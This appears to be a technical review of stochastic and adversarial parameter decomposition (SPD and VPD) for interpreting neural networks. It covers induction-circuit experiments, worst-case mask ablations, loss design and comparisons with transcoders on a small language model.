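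The result for the input matrix is less impressive than it sounds. SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available there, so the experiment couldn't show that it would stop at 100. The inputs also occupy 100 linearly independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, so a rank-one piece can read each one without picking up the others. The bottleneck is the 50 neurons, and everything after them remains in one undivided block. Bhagat and colleagues also question whether this network computes in superposition, which weakens the test further.

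Versions with more layers give stronger evidence that SPD finds the right number of pieces. With the neurons divided between two layers and 400 subcomponents available per matrix, SPD still found 100 for the input matrices, one for each function. In a new three-layer network with 17 neurons per layer and 102 functions, it again found one per function. In both cases, the output matrices formed a single component that spanned all the layers. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

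These multilayer results depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' connections to the neurons were slightly too strong on average, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

### What SPD still needs from the researcher

The number of important subcomponents can now differ between inputs, so nobody has to choose $k$. SPD also measures the effect of shrinking a subcomponent, while APD estimated it from a gradient. This matters most for attention, where a gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a large score.

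Users still have to choose the weight on minimality. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as much more forgiving than $k$, but in the toy models with $p=2$ it ranged from 0.000005 to 0.0001. Goodfire, where the method's developers work, acknowledges in its summary *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings and requires a nontrivial amount of computation.

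Bushnaq and colleagues suggest some checks for networks that nobody understands yet. At least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. One could also insert an identity matrix into a language model and test whether SPD recovers it as a single component. Passing would show that the settings work for a simple linear map, but not necessarily for the rest of the model.

### Importance in a sequence

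SPD's importance networks each receive one number from one position, which is too little information for a transformer. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Both occurrences of "bank" can produce the same value vector, but the second is probably more important when the model processes "manager". SPD's importance network would have to give both the same score, so it would either keep a subcomponent the model doesn't need at the first "bank" or remove one it needs at the second.

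Christensen and Smith therefore put a small attention layer with a single head in front of the importance networks. At each position, it gathers information from the other tokens, taking their distance and position into account. The result is joined to the current token's own vector:

$$\bar x_n=\big[\text{attention}(x)_n,\;x_n\big],\qquad g_{c,n}=\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\bar x_n)\big).$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the MLP for subcomponent $c$, and $\sigma$ is the function that clips its output. The importance of a subcomponent at "bank" can now depend on the rest of the sentence.

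The slowdown grows with the length of the text. At 16 tokens, training ran at 10 steps per second, compared with 12 for the original importance network. At 1,024 tokens, it ran at 6 steps per second, compared with 9 for the original, and dropped to 2 without optimised attention code.

A more powerful importance network might also compute the answer itself and select subcomponents that produce it. Random masks make this harder, since the answer has to stay correct when the unselected subcomponents are partly present. Christensen and Smith also added a reconstruction loss in which each mask equals its subcomponent's importance, because the loss with random masks gives a noisier signal.

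### Decomposing an induction circuit

Besides a small experiment on facts in GPT-2 Small, Christensen and Smith tested the new version on a transformer trained to do induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A special token $s$ appears at a random place in a sequence and again at the end. The model must output the token $m$ that followed the first $s$. For example, after "... $s$ dog ... $s$", the answer is "dog".

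The model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers and a vocabulary of 128 tokens. The expected solution has two steps. In the first layer, $m$ attends to the $s$ before it and receives the information that it follows $s$. In the second layer, the final $s$ uses that information to attend to $m$ and copies the identity of $m$.

SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix. It used far fewer:

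| Matrix | Token where the model needs it | Average number needed at that token | Total number used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| First key | first $s$ | 1 | 1 |
| First value | first $s$ | 1 | 1 |
| Second query | final $s$ | 1 | 1 |
| Second key | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Second value | $m$ | 5.05 | 11 |

The locations match the expected circuit. The first key subcomponent makes each token match the position immediately after it, which lets $m$ find the preceding $s$. Removing the position information from $m$'s query lowered its attention to the first $s$ from 1.0 to about 0.09.

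The second value matrix's task is harder because it has to carry the identity of $m$. Christensen and Smith believe one direction isn't enough to distinguish 128 tokens. The model needs only about five of the 11 subcomponents at a time, which suggests that different tokens use different combinations. It isn't clear what the individual subcomponents represent. SPD had only 100 subcomponents available, so it could not have learned a separate one for each of the 128 tokens.

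Christensen and Smith compared SPD with a simpler method based on the singular value decomposition. At each step, the simpler method removes the smallest remaining singular piece from whichever matrix this affects the output least. SPD matched the model's output with fewer pieces. But the simpler method is a fairly weak baseline, because it always removes the smallest piece in a matrix first, and small singular pieces can matter. The learned masks of Ahmad and colleagues would have been a stronger comparison.

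### The same answer with different attention

The decomposed model's output was very close to the original model's, with a reconstruction loss of about 0.0001 when only the important subcomponents remained. Its attention patterns matched less closely, with a KL divergence between the two models' patterns of 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. If the original model gave all its attention to one token, a divergence of 0.385 would mean that the decomposed model gave that token only 68%.

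Christensen and Smith don't explain the first-layer error, which could be harmless. At most positions, the first query matrix has no important subcomponents, and removing all of them sets the attention scores to zero. Attention then spreads evenly over the available tokens, whatever the original model did. This wouldn't affect the answer if the final $s$ never uses those positions. But the second query matrix is also unimportant at most positions, so this explanation works only if the original second layer already spread its attention almost evenly there, or if the layers differ in some other way.

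An error at $m$ would be more serious, because the first step of the circuit would then work differently in the decomposed model. Measuring the error separately at $m$ would show whether this is the case. Until then, the experiment gives good evidence that these subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but weaker evidence that they describe everything the first layer does.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes another way that matching the output can give an incomplete circuit. Suppose two subcomponents each add 5 to one token's attention score, and the only other token has a score of 0. Together they give the first token an attention weight of 0.99995, and either one alone gives it 0.993. Since removing one barely changes the output, the minimality loss favours treating it as unimportant, even though the original model uses both.

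This happened in a two-layer attention model built to contain such redundancy. The decomposition missed many attention subcomponents and left their equivalents in the catch-all component, the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Losing one of two redundant subcomponents hardly changes the attention patterns, so checking them wouldn't necessarily reveal the omission. The small second-layer error in the induction model therefore doesn't prove that SPD found everything there.

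## Testing the pieces with worst-case ablations

SPD's random masks rarely produce the most damaging combinations. This matters more in a large model, where the effects of thousands of independent masks tend to average out. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on language models, they found faults that hadn't appeared in the toy models, and concluded that they had paid too little attention to the worst case.

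Their 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps most of SPD but searches for the masks that change the output most. It also adds a component to each sum so that the total exactly equals the original weight matrix, and a penalty on how often the model needs each subcomponent. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents.

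### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, so that removing both changes nothing. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the squared error is

$$(3m_A-3m_B)^2.$$

If both subcomponents have an importance of 0, each mask can take any value from 0 to 1. VPD looks for the worst values by gradient ascent. It calculates how the error would change if each mask changed slightly, then moves every mask in the direction that increases the error. If a step would take a mask outside its range, VPD stops it at the limit. Starting from masks of 0.6 and 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, the search takes two steps:

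| | $m_A$ | $m_B$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| After one step | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| After two steps | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Random masks would give an average error of 1.5. Gradient ascent also works with thousands of subcomponents because it can adjust all the masks at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues count both subcomponents as important on this input, even though removing them together would not change the output. Their rule requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, and here it changes if only one of the two is removed.

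### Pieces that work alone but not together

SPD's subcomponents only approximately add up to the original matrix. VPD assigns the difference to a catch-all component, written $\Delta$, for each matrix $W^l$:

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_cu^l_c(v^l_c)^\top.$$

The sum is now exact by definition. Unlike a subcomponent, $\Delta$ can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. VPD discourages this by fixing $\Delta$'s importance at 0 on every input. Its mask can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, and the search for damaging masks also includes this mask.

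An exact sum can still be misleading. Take the identity matrix in two dimensions, and give it one piece for each of the directions $e_1=(1,0)$, $e_2=(0,1)$ and $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=e_1e_1^\top+e_2e_2^\top+dd^\top+\Delta,\qquad\Delta=-dd^\top.$$

The first two pieces already add up to the identity, so $\Delta$ has to cancel the third. If the network only ever receives these three inputs, each seems to need just one piece. The third piece alone, for example, turns $d$ into $d$, which is correct. But the first two pieces together also turn $d$ into $d$, so the output depends on what else is present:

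| Present on input $d$, besides its own piece | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $d$ |
| The other two pieces and $\Delta$ | $d$ |
| The other two pieces | $2d$ |
| $\Delta$ | $0$ |

This is the parameter version of feature splitting. The third piece does nothing the first two couldn't do, but it lowers the number of pieces $d$ seems to need from two to one. Without the any-combination rule, minimality would favour this split over the correct one, which has two pieces and no $\Delta$. Penalising a large $\Delta$ wouldn't prevent this, because an ordinary fourth subcomponent with an importance of 0 could store $-dd^\top$ instead.

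The rule also allows researchers to combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose the set of components $S_1$ explains the output on $x_1$, and $S_2$ explains it on $x_2$. If the output survives any combination of unimportant components, the two sets together should work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1,\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big)\approx f(x_1,\theta^*),\qquad f\Big(x_2,\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big)\approx f(x_2,\theta^*).$$

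The three-piece split of the identity fails here. The first piece explains $e_1$ and the third explains $d$, but together they turn $d$, which is about $(0.71,0.71)$, into $(1.41,0.71)$. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model. They don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

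### The five losses

VPD trains on batches of $B$ texts, each $T$ tokens long. Write $g^l_{b,t,c}$ for the importance of subcomponent $c$ of matrix $l$ at token $t$ of text $b$. Adding up its powers gives a measure of how much the batch needs that subcomponent:

$$s^l_c=\sum_{b,t}\big(g^l_{b,t,c}\big)^p.$$

With $N$ for the number of weights in the decomposed matrices, the five losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\Delta}=\frac1N\sum_{l,i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{i,j}\big)^2,$$

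$$\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c,$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c\log_2\big(1+s^l_c\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac1B\sum_bD\big(f(x_b,W),f(x_b,W'(r^{\text{random}}))\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_r\frac1B\sum_bD\big(f(x_b,W),f(x_b,W'(r))\big).$$

As in SPD, the masks are $m=g+(1-g)r$, $W'(r)$ stands for the masked matrices, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs. The total loss is a weighted sum:

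| Loss | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 | Keep the catch-all components small |
| Importance | 0.0002 | Need few subcomponents at each token |
| Frequency | 0.0001 | Separate jobs that share a subcomponent |
| Stochastic | 0.5 | Survive random masks |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | Survive the most damaging masks found |

The $\Delta$ loss is SPD's faithfulness loss under a new name. Its weight is very large because the average squared entry of $\Delta$ ended up at only 0.0000024. With that weight, the loss contributed about 24 of the final total of 24.6. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the exact weight made little difference.

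The exponent $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p=2$, an importance of 0.1 receives 1% of the penalty for an importance of 1, which makes the optimisation easier. At $p=0.4$ it receives 40%, so the loss is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

SPD used one loss that masked every matrix together and another that masked one at a time, which required a separate run for each matrix. VPD replaces them with a single loss that needs only one run. At each token, VPD draws a random number from 1 to 24 and masks that many matrices, which covers both of SPD's cases and everything in between.

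A full search for the worst masks at every training step would take too long, so VPD keeps the values of $r$ from one step to the next and improves them three times per step. Each value belongs to one token position in one of the batch's 64 slots, and each slot receives a new text at every step. The shortcut could fail if the search became stuck on masks that are no longer damaging, so evaluation always starts a new search.

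VPD also replaces SPD's tiny importance networks with one large transformer. This transformer reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at every token, including later ones, and outputs all 38,912 importances. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has. By a rough estimate of parameters times training tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

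To make it harder for such a powerful network to just select whatever subcomponents give the right answer, VPD never trains on masks equal to the importances. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on these masks easily gives almost perfect reconstruction with them, without capturing more of the original computation. Christensen and Smith did train on such masks, so the very low error of their decomposed induction model is weaker evidence than it appears, although they also trained with random masks.

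A smaller change is to keep masks from falling below zero. SPD let them fall slightly below zero during training, which Bushnaq and colleagues found made training unstable. Preventing negative masks also largely eliminated a problem in the compressed-computation network, where SPD needlessly split the output matrix when the weight on minimality was too high.

### How much damage the search can do

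To test the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks on 128 new texts of 512 tokens each, using the same values of $r$ for all the texts. The last column shows each divergence as the probability that the masked model would give a token if the original model were certain of it.

| Search steps | KL divergence | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
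| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | almost zero |
| 320 | 40.2 | almost zero |

For comparison, random masks on a random selection of matrices gave a divergence of 0.24. With masks from a 20-step search, the model still wrote text that was not entirely nonsensical. With 160 steps, its predictions were worse than giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which gives a divergence of at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67.2. By this measure, removing only supposedly unimportant parts can therefore do more than half as much damage as removing all the matrices.

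The adversarial loss still helps. In an otherwise identical control run without it, the decomposition did considerably worse when $r$ was small, that is, when most of each unimportant subcomponent was missing. Random masks rarely produce this situation.

The loss also affected which subcomponents appeared in Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams of how the model handles particular prompts. In a forum post about the work, they report that worst-case ablation seemed important for identifying the subcomponents the output really depends on. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding a small subnetwork responsible for a behaviour, since those methods usually check only one way of removing the rest of the network. This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show that any particular published subnetwork is wrong.

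### How much robustness is enough

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why with a theoretical network that stores more circuits than it has neurons. Only a few circuits are active on any input, but each inactive one adds a little noise to the output. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so most of it cancels.

Suppose there are 1,000 inactive circuits, each adding either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.3 in size, because the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. An unrestricted search could remove every circuit with a negative contribution, and the remaining 500 or so would add about 5, enough to change the output. Each inactive circuit would then have to count as important even though the network isn't using it, so the test would reject a correct decomposition.

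Using the same $r$ for all the texts reduces this problem. The noise from one circuit changes from text to text, so masks that remove the negative contributions on one text will remove many positive ones on another. The search has to find a more systematic fault to do damage across the whole batch.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend this restriction with an example. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology. The edited model should still behave normally on other texts. Such an edit is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, it would probably disrupt the model only on that text, whereas a systematic fault could disrupt it on many.

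By this standard, the last rows of the table are worrying, since a single set of $r$ values ruined the predictions across 128 texts. But the search could adjust tens of thousands of values, so it might have overfitted to those texts. Testing the same values on new texts would help show whether it did. The number of steps also isn't a natural measure of robustness, because the damage from 20 steps depends on their size and on how good the search method is.

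Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations people actually want to make are unlikely to break it on the inputs they care about. On this view, leaving out the inactive circuits is usually worth it, because it makes an explanation much shorter and only slightly less faithful.

This rule is sensible for someone planning a particular edit. It is harder to apply to the larger aim of combining many local explanations, because nobody can list in advance all the combinations that will come up. Bushnaq and colleagues believe much greater robustness is achievable. They describe their search as relatively primitive and suggest focusing it on combinations of subcomponents needed for other texts in the batch, which are more like the changes a researcher would make.

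### Separating jobs that share a subcomponent

Restricting subcomponents to rank one doesn't guarantee that each does only one job. If two mechanisms write along the same direction $u$ but read different directions, their sum still has rank one:

$$uv_A^\top+uv_B^\top=u(v_A+v_B)^\top.$$

Suppose the model depends on the first mechanism at 500 tokens in a batch and on the second at 500 others. A single merged subcomponent would be important at 1,000 tokens and two separate ones at 500 each, so the importance loss is the same either way and doesn't favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when the input pointed along its read direction and an unrelated job when the input pointed the opposite way.

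They also give a theoretical example in which layers 21 neurons wide contain 64 rank-one circuits, with one active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so each group sums to a single rank-one matrix. The importance loss is just as low with eight subcomponents as with 64.

The frequency loss breaks the tie because it grows slightly faster than the number of uses. For importances of 1, the merged subcomponent has a penalty of $1{,}000\times\log_2(1{,}001)\approx9{,}967$, before dividing by the number of tokens. The two separate subcomponents have a combined penalty of $2\times500\times\log_2(501)\approx8{,}969$. With VPD's weights, separating them lowers the sum of the importance and frequency penalties by about 8%.

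This loss rewards splitting a subcomponent only when different inputs need different parts of it, and the reconstruction losses test whether the unused part can be removed. Cutting a subcomponent into two identical halves still doubles its penalty, as it did in SPD, which discourages feature splitting.

There is also an argument for the logarithm from description length. Storing a subcomponent with $b$ bits of precision per number leaves a rounding error roughly proportional to $2^{-b}$. The error affects the output only when the subcomponent is important, so rounding does more total damage to a frequently used one. If the damage per use grows with the $n$th power of the rounding error, keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

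$$b>\frac1n\log_2s+\text{constant},$$

where $s$ is the number of uses. With $n=2$, for example, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit of precision. Describing which weights each input uses therefore takes a total number of bits that includes a term growing like $s\log_2s$.

This derivation assumes that the same small change does similar damage for every subcomponent and input. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by experiment and are not confident it is the best one. A subcomponent can have rank one and rarely be important but still take part in a complicated computation, because its effect depends on how it combines with others at the MLP neurons. Researchers do not yet have a general measure of how simple such computations are.

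The extra loss also adds a weight to adjust. If this weight is too low, VPD tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each doing several unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting at half the weight on importance, which is usually one of the most sensitive settings. Applying VPD to a new model normally means adjusting six settings, and the two learning rates, one for training and one for the search, are among those that need the most adjustment.

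### Grouping subcomponents into components

VPD has a general procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms, which SPD lacked. The procedure applies the minimum description length principle after training.

Bushnaq and colleagues count a group as in use at a token if any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01. For $k$ groups, let $s_i$ be the number of tokens at which group $i$ is in use and $r_i$ the number of subcomponents it contains. The description length is

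$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2k+\alpha r_i\big).$$

This is Braun and colleagues' description length summed over a batch, with the number of subcomponents in place of the rank.

Take two single subcomponents, each in use at $s$ tokens, and let $q$ be the share of those tokens at which the other is in use too. Kept apart, they take $2s(\log_2k+\alpha)$ bits. Merged, they are in use at $(2-q)s$ tokens and take $(2-q)s(\log_2k+2\alpha)$. Ignoring the tiny effect on the other labels, merging saves bits if

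$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that occur together half the time merge if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. If they occur together 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 60. $\alpha$ therefore determines how often two subcomponents must occur together to count as one mechanism.

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step, it calculates how the description length would change if each pair of groups were merged, and ranks the pairs from best to worst. Always choosing the best pair could lead to a poor final grouping, so the procedure picks a pair at random, with a probability that falls exponentially down the ranking. With Bushnaq and colleagues' settings, it chooses the best pair about 18% of the time and one of the best five about 63% of the time. It continues until only one group is left, then returns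 to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description.

This only works for subcomponents that are important at the same token. A query and a key work together in attention but usually act at different tokens. In Christensen and Smith's induction model, for example, each query acts at a later token than the key it matches. The procedure would probably produce one group for each of the three tokens where the model needs subcomponents, which would separate both queries from their keys.

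Bushnaq and colleagues paid little attention to the search over $\alpha$ or the resulting groups, and rarely used the groups in their analyses, because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. Grouping subcomponents by how often they occur together may still be a sound idea. In an informal test on small networks with known mechanisms, Goodfire found that it worked better than grouping them by the geometry of the loss.

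Grouping subcomponents after training also makes the worst-case test stricter than necessary. Suppose one layer writes a number into the residual stream, a later layer subtracts it, and the two subcomponents belong to one mechanism. On some inputs, the number has no effect in between, so the whole mechanism can be removed. If VPD treated the mechanism as one component, both parts would share a mask and always cancel. But VPD tests them separately, and removing only one changes the output, so it has to count both as important.

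The reverse error can't happen if the test succeeds, because if removing subcomponents in every combination preserves the output, so does removing any group of them. VPD may therefore overestimate how many subcomponents an input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this makes much difference in practice. They suggest forming the groups during training, so that subcomponents in the same group could share a mask.

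## A decomposed language model compared with neurons, transcoders and sparse networks

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They split only the 28 million or so parameters in its attention and MLP matrices, of which there are six per layer. The other parameters are in the embedding, the table of vectors that represents the model's vocabulary, and they left the embedding whole.

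Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, VPD used 9,972. The rest had an average importance below one in a million. At a typical token the model needs 205 subcomponents, which is about 2% of those in use, or eight or nine per matrix. The layers differ a lot:

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed at a typical token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

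The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so the subcomponents in use probably can't add up to the full weights. The query matrix in layer 1, for example, has only 15 subcomponents in use, while a matrix of its size can have rank 768. Whatever is missing must be in the catch-all component $\Delta$ or in subcomponents that are almost never needed. Leaving these out is acceptable only if the model runs well without them.

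### Running the model on fewer pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The original model's 2.71 corresponds to a geometric average probability of 6.7%. All the other rows leave out $\Delta$.

| Subcomponents present | Cross-entropy | Typical probability | Pretraining compute recovered |
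|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All, at full size | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The last column converts each loss into the share of total training computation that the original model had used when it reached that loss. Models improve quickly at first and then very slowly, so small differences in loss near the end of training represent a lot of computation. Here the last 0.01 of improvement took 17.6% of the computation, and the last 0.23 took 88%.

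That explains part of the fall from 82% to between 8% and 27%. The rest comes from what each test removes. The test that gives 82% removes only $\Delta$, so it shows that the subcomponents together make up nearly the whole model, but doesn't test the importances. The tests that give the lower figures shrink or remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents. If these made no difference, every row would have the same loss. Removing all of them raises the loss by 0.22, and random masks raise it less because they leave half of each unimportant subcomponent in place on average.

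Researchers rarely report these figures, which makes it hard to compare VPD with other methods. Bushnaq and colleagues found one precedent, the large sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which recovered 10% while replacing only a single layer. The closest equivalents for VPD are the rows that keep only the important subcomponents, where it recovers 8% to 12%. VPD therefore scores similarly on a harder task, since it decomposes every layer. However, the two models differ greatly in size, and the comparison assumes that both received a similarly efficient amount of training. Training a model for longer than is efficient uses a lot of computation for tiny gains, which lowers the percentage recovered at any given increase in loss.

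### Transcoders, before and after matching the training

A more direct comparison uses the same language model for every method. Bushnaq and colleagues trained ordinary (per-layer) transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose.

A method that uses more pieces should reproduce the model better, so the comparison has to account for the number of active pieces. It isn't obvious how to count them, and there are three counts. The simplest compares the active units in each transcoder with the important subcomponents in each matrix. But VPD needs two matrices to reproduce one MLP layer, while one cross-layer unit can contribute to all four layers, so the second count includes everything that contributes to one layer's output. The third counts the parameters in the active pieces.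 A per-layer unit has 1,536 parameters, 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, which is 768 plus the hidden layer's width of 3,072. A cross-layer unit that writes to four layers also has 3,840, with 768 for reading and 768 for writing to each layer.

VPD did better on all three counts, with a smaller rise in cross-entropy for the same number of active pieces or parameters. But VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained to copy each MLP layer's output, including details that later layers may ignore.

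Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final predictions, as in VPD. The inputs to each transcoder could be clean, taken from the residual stream of the original model, or have accumulated errors, taken from a stream that already contains the mistakes of earlier transcoders. They also trained some transcoders with only one MLP layer replaced at a time. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders.

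| Trained with | Tested in the same way | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with accumulated errors |
| Accumulated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with clean inputs |
| One layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four replaced |

VPD scored between about 0.32 and 0.42 in all three tests. Its advantage disappears when the transcoders are trained on final predictions and tested under the conditions they were trained for. With clean inputs and 16 active units, for example, a per-layer transcoder scored about 0.23, better than VPD's 0.42. Oddly, VPD's scores here are worse than the rise of 0.23 in the earlier table, where the masks also covered the attention matrices, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

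The transcoders' poor results in unfamiliar tests suggest that they learned something besides the MLP layers' computations. A transcoder trained with accumulated errors can learn to correct them, which the original MLP never had to do. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's somewhat higher loss as an expected drawback of being faithful to the original computation.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the training still wasn't fully matched. VPD trains on constantly changing combinations of masks, which include cases similar to all three tests, while each transcoder trained in only one way. Training a transcoder on a mixture of the three would show how much of VPD's stability comes from using the original weights and how much from more varied training.

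### Finding the intruder

A small number of pieces is more useful if people can tell what each one does. VPD produced some subcomponents with fairly obvious roles in attention, including one that matters mainly at conjunctions such as "and" and "but". To compare the methods more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test. A language model receives several texts that activate the same unit and one that doesn't, and has to identify the one that doesn't. The task should be easier if the unit responds to a coherent category. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

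For VPD, whether a subcomponent counted as active was judged by its causal importance. VPD's scores were much better when importances below 0.1 were ignored. With that cutoff, VPD matched transcoders with ordinary layer-by-layer training and scored better than transcoders trained on final predictions.

There is good reason to ignore low importance values. Removing subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 raised the cross-entropy by only 0.01, so these weak activations contribute little. The transcoders in the comparison also discard weak activations, because they keep only the largest ones in each batch. However, the threshold limits the conclusion to the stronger uses of each subcomponent. The test also measures only whether the texts have something in common, so a subcomponent could pass even if nobody understood its effect on the output.

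### More capacity, but not more pieces

A coherent unit may still be a fragment of a more general one. VPD's masks are meant to prevent such feature splitting.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens, a different threshold from the one used for the figure of 9,972. The reconstruction and the number of subcomponents needed per token also changed little. In transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units, however, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

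They then checked whether the extra transcoder units were fragments of existing ones. For each unit in the smaller transcoder, they looked for units in the larger one with a similar output direction (cosine similarity above 0.5). In per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of units had more than one match, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD decompositions.

The stable number of subcomponents is strong evidence that VPD doesn't split features simply because it has room to. The matching test is weaker evidence, because a subcomponent without several matches may have no match at all. This is a real possibility, since separate runs of VPD often find quite different subcomponents.

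### Whether two runs find the same mechanisms

Training starts from random values, which depend on a number called the seed. If a method finds mechanisms that exist in the network, one might expect it to find the same ones from any seed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured agreement with the mean maximum cosine similarity. For every vector in one decomposition, this takes the most similar vector in another and averages the similarities:

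$$\text{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac1{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\cos(a,b).$$

| Compared across seeds | Similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, write directions $u$ | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, read directions $v$ | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents $uv^\top$ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 | not given |
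| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 | not given |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 | not given |

The average agreement of 0.48 is far above chance but not close to 1. It could mean that every write direction is about 60 degrees from its closest match, or that about 40% of the directions match exactly and the rest match no better than before training. The difference matters because in the second case researchers could trust the subcomponents that reappear.

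Whole subcomponents agree less because both of their directions have to match. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions:

$$\cos(uv^\top,u'v'^\top)=\cos(u,u')\cos(v,v').$$

Two directions that each match at about 0.5 therefore give a similarity of only about 0.25.

Some disagreement between seeds is harmless, because two runs could split the same mechanism along different directions, as with the identity matrix, where only the sum of the two pieces mattered. If such splits caused the disagreement, grouping the subcomponents should restore agreement, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Different splits may still explain some of the disagreement, because Bushnaq and colleagues paid little attention to the quality of the groups.

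Transcoders trained layer by layer agree across seeds much more than VPD does, perhaps because they have to reproduce every detail of a layer's output, which leaves fewer good solutions. But this agreement doesn't prove success, because a method can make the same mistake with every seed. For example, the incentive that led Olah's toy transcoder to memorise a common input would be present with any seed.

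Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the similarities matter. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than agreement. This position is coherent, but it implies that a subcomponent would be one useful way to divide the computation, and that a claim that the network has a particular mechanism would need support from other decompositions. The position also relies on VPD being faithful, which is in doubt because VPD fails under long searches for damaging masks. It would help to know whether decompositions from different seeds predict the same effects when researchers edit the model.

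### What neurons can do without training

Decompositions can disagree with each other, but neurons avoid this problem because the network's architecture determines what they are. They also need no additional training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any new learned dictionary with neurons. The sparsity comparison between VPD and transcoders didn't include neurons, so it is unknown whether 205 subcomponents is fewer than the number of neurons and other existing parts that the same model needs at a typical token.

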